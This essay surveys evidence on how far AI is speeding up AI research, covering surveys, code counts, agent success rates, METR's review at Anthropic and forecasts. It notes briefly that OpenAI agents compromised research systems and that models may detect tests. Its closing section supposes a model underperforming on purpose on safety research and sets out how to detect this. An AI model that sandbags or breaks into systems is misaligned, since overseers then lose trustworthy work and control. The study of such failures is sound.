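In late 2024 a handful of current and former researchers at leading AI companies estimated the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance was speeding up algorithmic progress. Most answers were around 1.1 to 1.2, though one was 2. At least two respondents seemed to confuse the multiplier with researcher uplift, which would usually make their answers too high.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. Even if a factor of 2 is accurate for AI researchers, it implies a progress multiplier of only about 1.5 under Greenblatt's weights.

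METR found some reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff reported less benefit than any other group, and they knew about the earlier trial in which programmers badly overestimated their gains. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect public work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

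Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. In Anthropic's survey the following month, the median self-reported gain in output was 4x.

### Eight times as much code

Counting code measures output without relying on engineers' estimates of their own speed. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

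Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the figure might imply in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, a July 2026 note. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI helps only with code, and the two kinds of work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, then eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by about 2.83 (√8).

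We don't know how the two kinds of work combine, but Kwa shows that this makes little difference to the uplift. If theta is −1, researchers with fast coding agents cut coding from 50% of their time to 17% and spend the rest on the other work. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must write it 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. At the other extreme, if extra code can largely replace other work, researchers spend 95% of their time coding, need to write code only 4.2 times as fast, and get an uplift of 3.07.

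The estimate depends this little on theta partly because the increase in code happens to be about eightfold. For small changes in theta around zero, the change in the estimate is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the factor by which code increases. This expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4. After a fiftyfold increase, the estimate would depend much more on theta.

Kwa's model doesn't correct for bad data, though. For example, AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's first programming trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by the middle estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the uplift to about 2.1. If AI also speeds up routine code more than critical code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.

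Some of the extra code may also go into what METR calls Cadillac tasks, such as a program that draws a map of all the tasks in a project. The model assumes that people divide their time to get the most research done, but some may write more code because working with an agent is fun. On the other hand, AI probably helps with some work besides coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

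Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.5 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.7. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI fell "well short of" doubling its pace of progress, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code as before. To double the pace of progress with the same compute, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5.

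### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, shows how often agents succeed at the tasks the company's researchers give them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) highlights how much success varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for inference (running a finished model for its users).

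The earlier formula, which accounts for checking time, gives a rough estimate of the speedup at these success rates. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher spends half an hour instructing the agent and checking its work. If every failure means doing the task by hand, a success rate of 23% gives a speedup of only 1.07, while 46% gives 1.4 and 79% gives 2.7. Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% therefore takes agents from barely worth using to clearly helpful. In practice, researchers may lose less time to failures than this, since an agent's partial work can be useful and a researcher can step in. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

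Agents can also run side by side. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the organisation did not necessarily have four times as much labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in August at list prices, and $2,400 in the November report. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Companies that spend this much presumably expect something in return, but competition may also lead them to spend before they know what they are getting.

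The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict. High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced. Getting help with broken experiments has already become less of a bottleneck. Attendance fell at the regular sessions staff held to provide that help, and one team stopped holding them.

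### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure progress itself, rather than inputs to it such as code and tasks. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, which was based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's index combining scores on many capability benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, either because the index understated the capability of Anthropic's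 older models or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies.

The data included several unreleased Anthropic models. One of them, Model 4, finished training in September or October and scored 178.6. Opus 5.5, the best public model listed in 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), scored 174.5. The same outlet has since reported that Model 4 made employees 12 times as productive. Even if employees said so, this would be their impression of individual speed, not a measure of the company's progress. Model 4 was also too new to have contributed much to the acceleration METR measured.

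METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times that of the earlier period. This is close to what Kwa's estimate implies, but the two figures compare different periods, and researchers in 2024 already had some help from AI.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but companies also use chips to test ideas. Once AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. If labour and research compute both double, the rate of progress doubles under Greenblatt's weights, but the extra labour alone would make progress only 1.46 times as fast. If AI caused half of Anthropic's acceleration,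 it contributed a factor of about 1.4.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because its agents could use them, AI was an indirect cause of that part too. But a forecaster who wants to know what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing should use Tadepalli's smaller figure.

New methods can also speed up progress without any help from AI. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found an earlier acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models and began training them more heavily with reinforcement learning. One of its four measures, which used unusual programming problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Progress may therefore have sped up mostly on the kinds of task companies were training for. METR's baseline period already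 includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain the change in late 2025, but a later improvement in training might.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it told readers what kinds of evidence were missing. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model.

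Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR used the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show exactly when a company passes 2.

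Such measurements will probably get less precise. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A benchmark can barely register a large improvement when models already score 98% on it.

### How forecasting models use the multiplier

The AI Futures Model, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, calculates the multiplier afresh as AI improves. In simplified form, it repeats these steps:

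1. Estimate how much coding today's AI can do, and add it to what people do.
2. Combine this labour with the available compute to get the number of experiments.
3. Multiply by research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, which AI can also improve.
4. Convert the result into better algorithms, allowing for the fact that improvements get harder to find.
5. Add the growth in training compute, work out how capable the next AI systems are, and return to step 1.

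The multiplier is the rate of algorithmic progress in step 4 divided by what that rate would have been without AI. It starts small and grows as AI takes over coding, then the work that requires research taste.

This feedback keeps growing only if better AI raises research productivity faster than the problems get harder. Suppose AI does nearly all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and the amount of AI labour doubles whenever algorithms become twice as efficient. With Greenblatt's weights, each doubling makes research 1.46 times as productive. If each doubling takes 20% more work than the last, and the first takes 12 months, the next two take 9.8 and 8.1 months. If each takes 80% more work, the feedback fades, and the next two take 14.8 and 18.1 months.

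Growth in compute can keep progress going even when the feedback would fade by itself. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling every year. With Greenblatt's weights, that makes research 1.6 times as productive each year without any extra labour. Compute will keep growing like this only as long as companies can afford the chips and find the electricity. If theta is below zero and the supply of chips is fixed, the feedback eventually fades however good AI gets at writing code, unless AI also gets more out of each experiment.

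Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that the multiplier keeps growing. The evidence for this is one change in the slope of a benchmark index, and the slope might have increased by a factor of as little as 1.1. Even if the change is real, it could be a one-time increase to a faster but steady pace.

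### Earlier forecasts and what happened

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put AI's multiplier on algorithmic progress at 1.13 for that month and 1.30 for December 2025. Some readers thought these figures were much too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's twofold speedup at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario, which many people had thought extreme. The comparison is loose because METR measured all progress on a set of benchmarks, whereas the scenario's figure covers only the part of algorithmic progress that AI adds.

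Other forecasts also failed to anticipate how fast the pace would change. METR measures AI systems by their *time horizon*, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the systems can complete about half the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a later update found that the horizons of recent models had doubled about every three and a half months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Over two years, the first trend would give 11-fold growth, while the faster trend would give more than 100-fold.

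This acceleration began before anyone reported that AI was greatly speeding up AI research, so AI's help was probably not the main cause. Reasoning models, which came from a new training method, are a likelier explanation. A forecaster can be right that progress will accelerate but wrong about why. The cause matters for later forecasts because the boost from a new training method may run out, while the boost from AI speeding up its own development may grow.

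In February 2026, Kwa published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. According to METR's *Notes*, it predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are different milestones, since a system can count as a researcher long before it does 99% of the work.

OpenAI says it met its earlier goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks when nobody helped them. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim because the definition allows human direction and doesn't set a success rate. Forecasts about such milestones are easier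 to judge when they specify how much human help is allowed and how often the system must succeed.

### Whether safety research gains as much

AI companies also want AI to help make AI safe. *Alignment* research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including when nobody is monitoring them. OpenAI argued in its September report that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If models become dangerous quickly, safety work may be able to keep up only by using a large supply of AI labour. The same agents that find bugs in a training run can search logs for signs of deception or build tests of a model's behaviour.

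Some safety research may gain more than capabilities research, because it needs less compute. If labour has a weight of 0.8 in such safety research, four times as much labour makes it three times as fast. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, the same increase makes capabilities research 2.1 times as fast.

But much of alignment research is hard to check. Researchers can test a model's mathematics on new problems, but to test its honesty they have to find out how it behaves when nothing suggests that it could be caught. A model that behaves well in a test may have detected that it was being tested. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's study of research tasks found a correlation of 0.78 between how good AI is at a task and how well the task suits reinforcement learning, which needs answers that a program can grade. If this pattern holds within AI research, AI will help most with the parts of safety research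 that resemble capabilities research.

If AI speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safeguards can be late even though both kinds of research got faster. Suppose a dangerous model and the safeguards for it are each 24 months away at the old pace. If capabilities research becomes twice as fast and safety research 1.5 times as fast, the model arrives after 12 months, when the safeguards are three-quarters finished. Delaying the model by four months would close the gap, provided that safety research continued at its faster pace.

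OpenAI accepts that safety research may not keep pace. When it published its September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after agents compromised its research systems. Much of the training that went ahead with Astra-class models in that period was meant to test security improvements, so pausing some training can make room for security work.

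### If a model does worse work on safety

Using AI for alignment also depends on the AI doing its best. A model could do worse work on safety research than it is capable of, without any sign of this in its reports. Researchers could test for this by giving it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities research. If the model completed 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and 16% when it was described as capabilities research, difficulty couldn't easily explain the gap, because the tasks were matched.

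Such a gap could arise because some safety research involves creating the behaviour that researchers want to prevent, for instance by teaching a model to evade monitoring so that they can improve the monitor. A model trained to avoid that behaviour might hold back when helping with such research. A poor attempt would do more harm than an open refusal, because researchers could wrongly conclude that a good idea had failed instead of looking for another way to do the work.

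Ordinary spot checks would probably miss a gap of this size, because an agent that fails at 84% of items under one description and 90% under the other looks much the same from day to day. Researchers would need about 490 independently graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need tasks with known answers, which are scarce in the kind of alignment research where they most want help.

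If the same gap existed across a company's whole research programme, safety researchers would get only five-eighths as much finished work from the same agents as capabilities researchers would. The company would have to repeat the comparison for each new model it uses for safety research, because a result for one model may not hold for the next.
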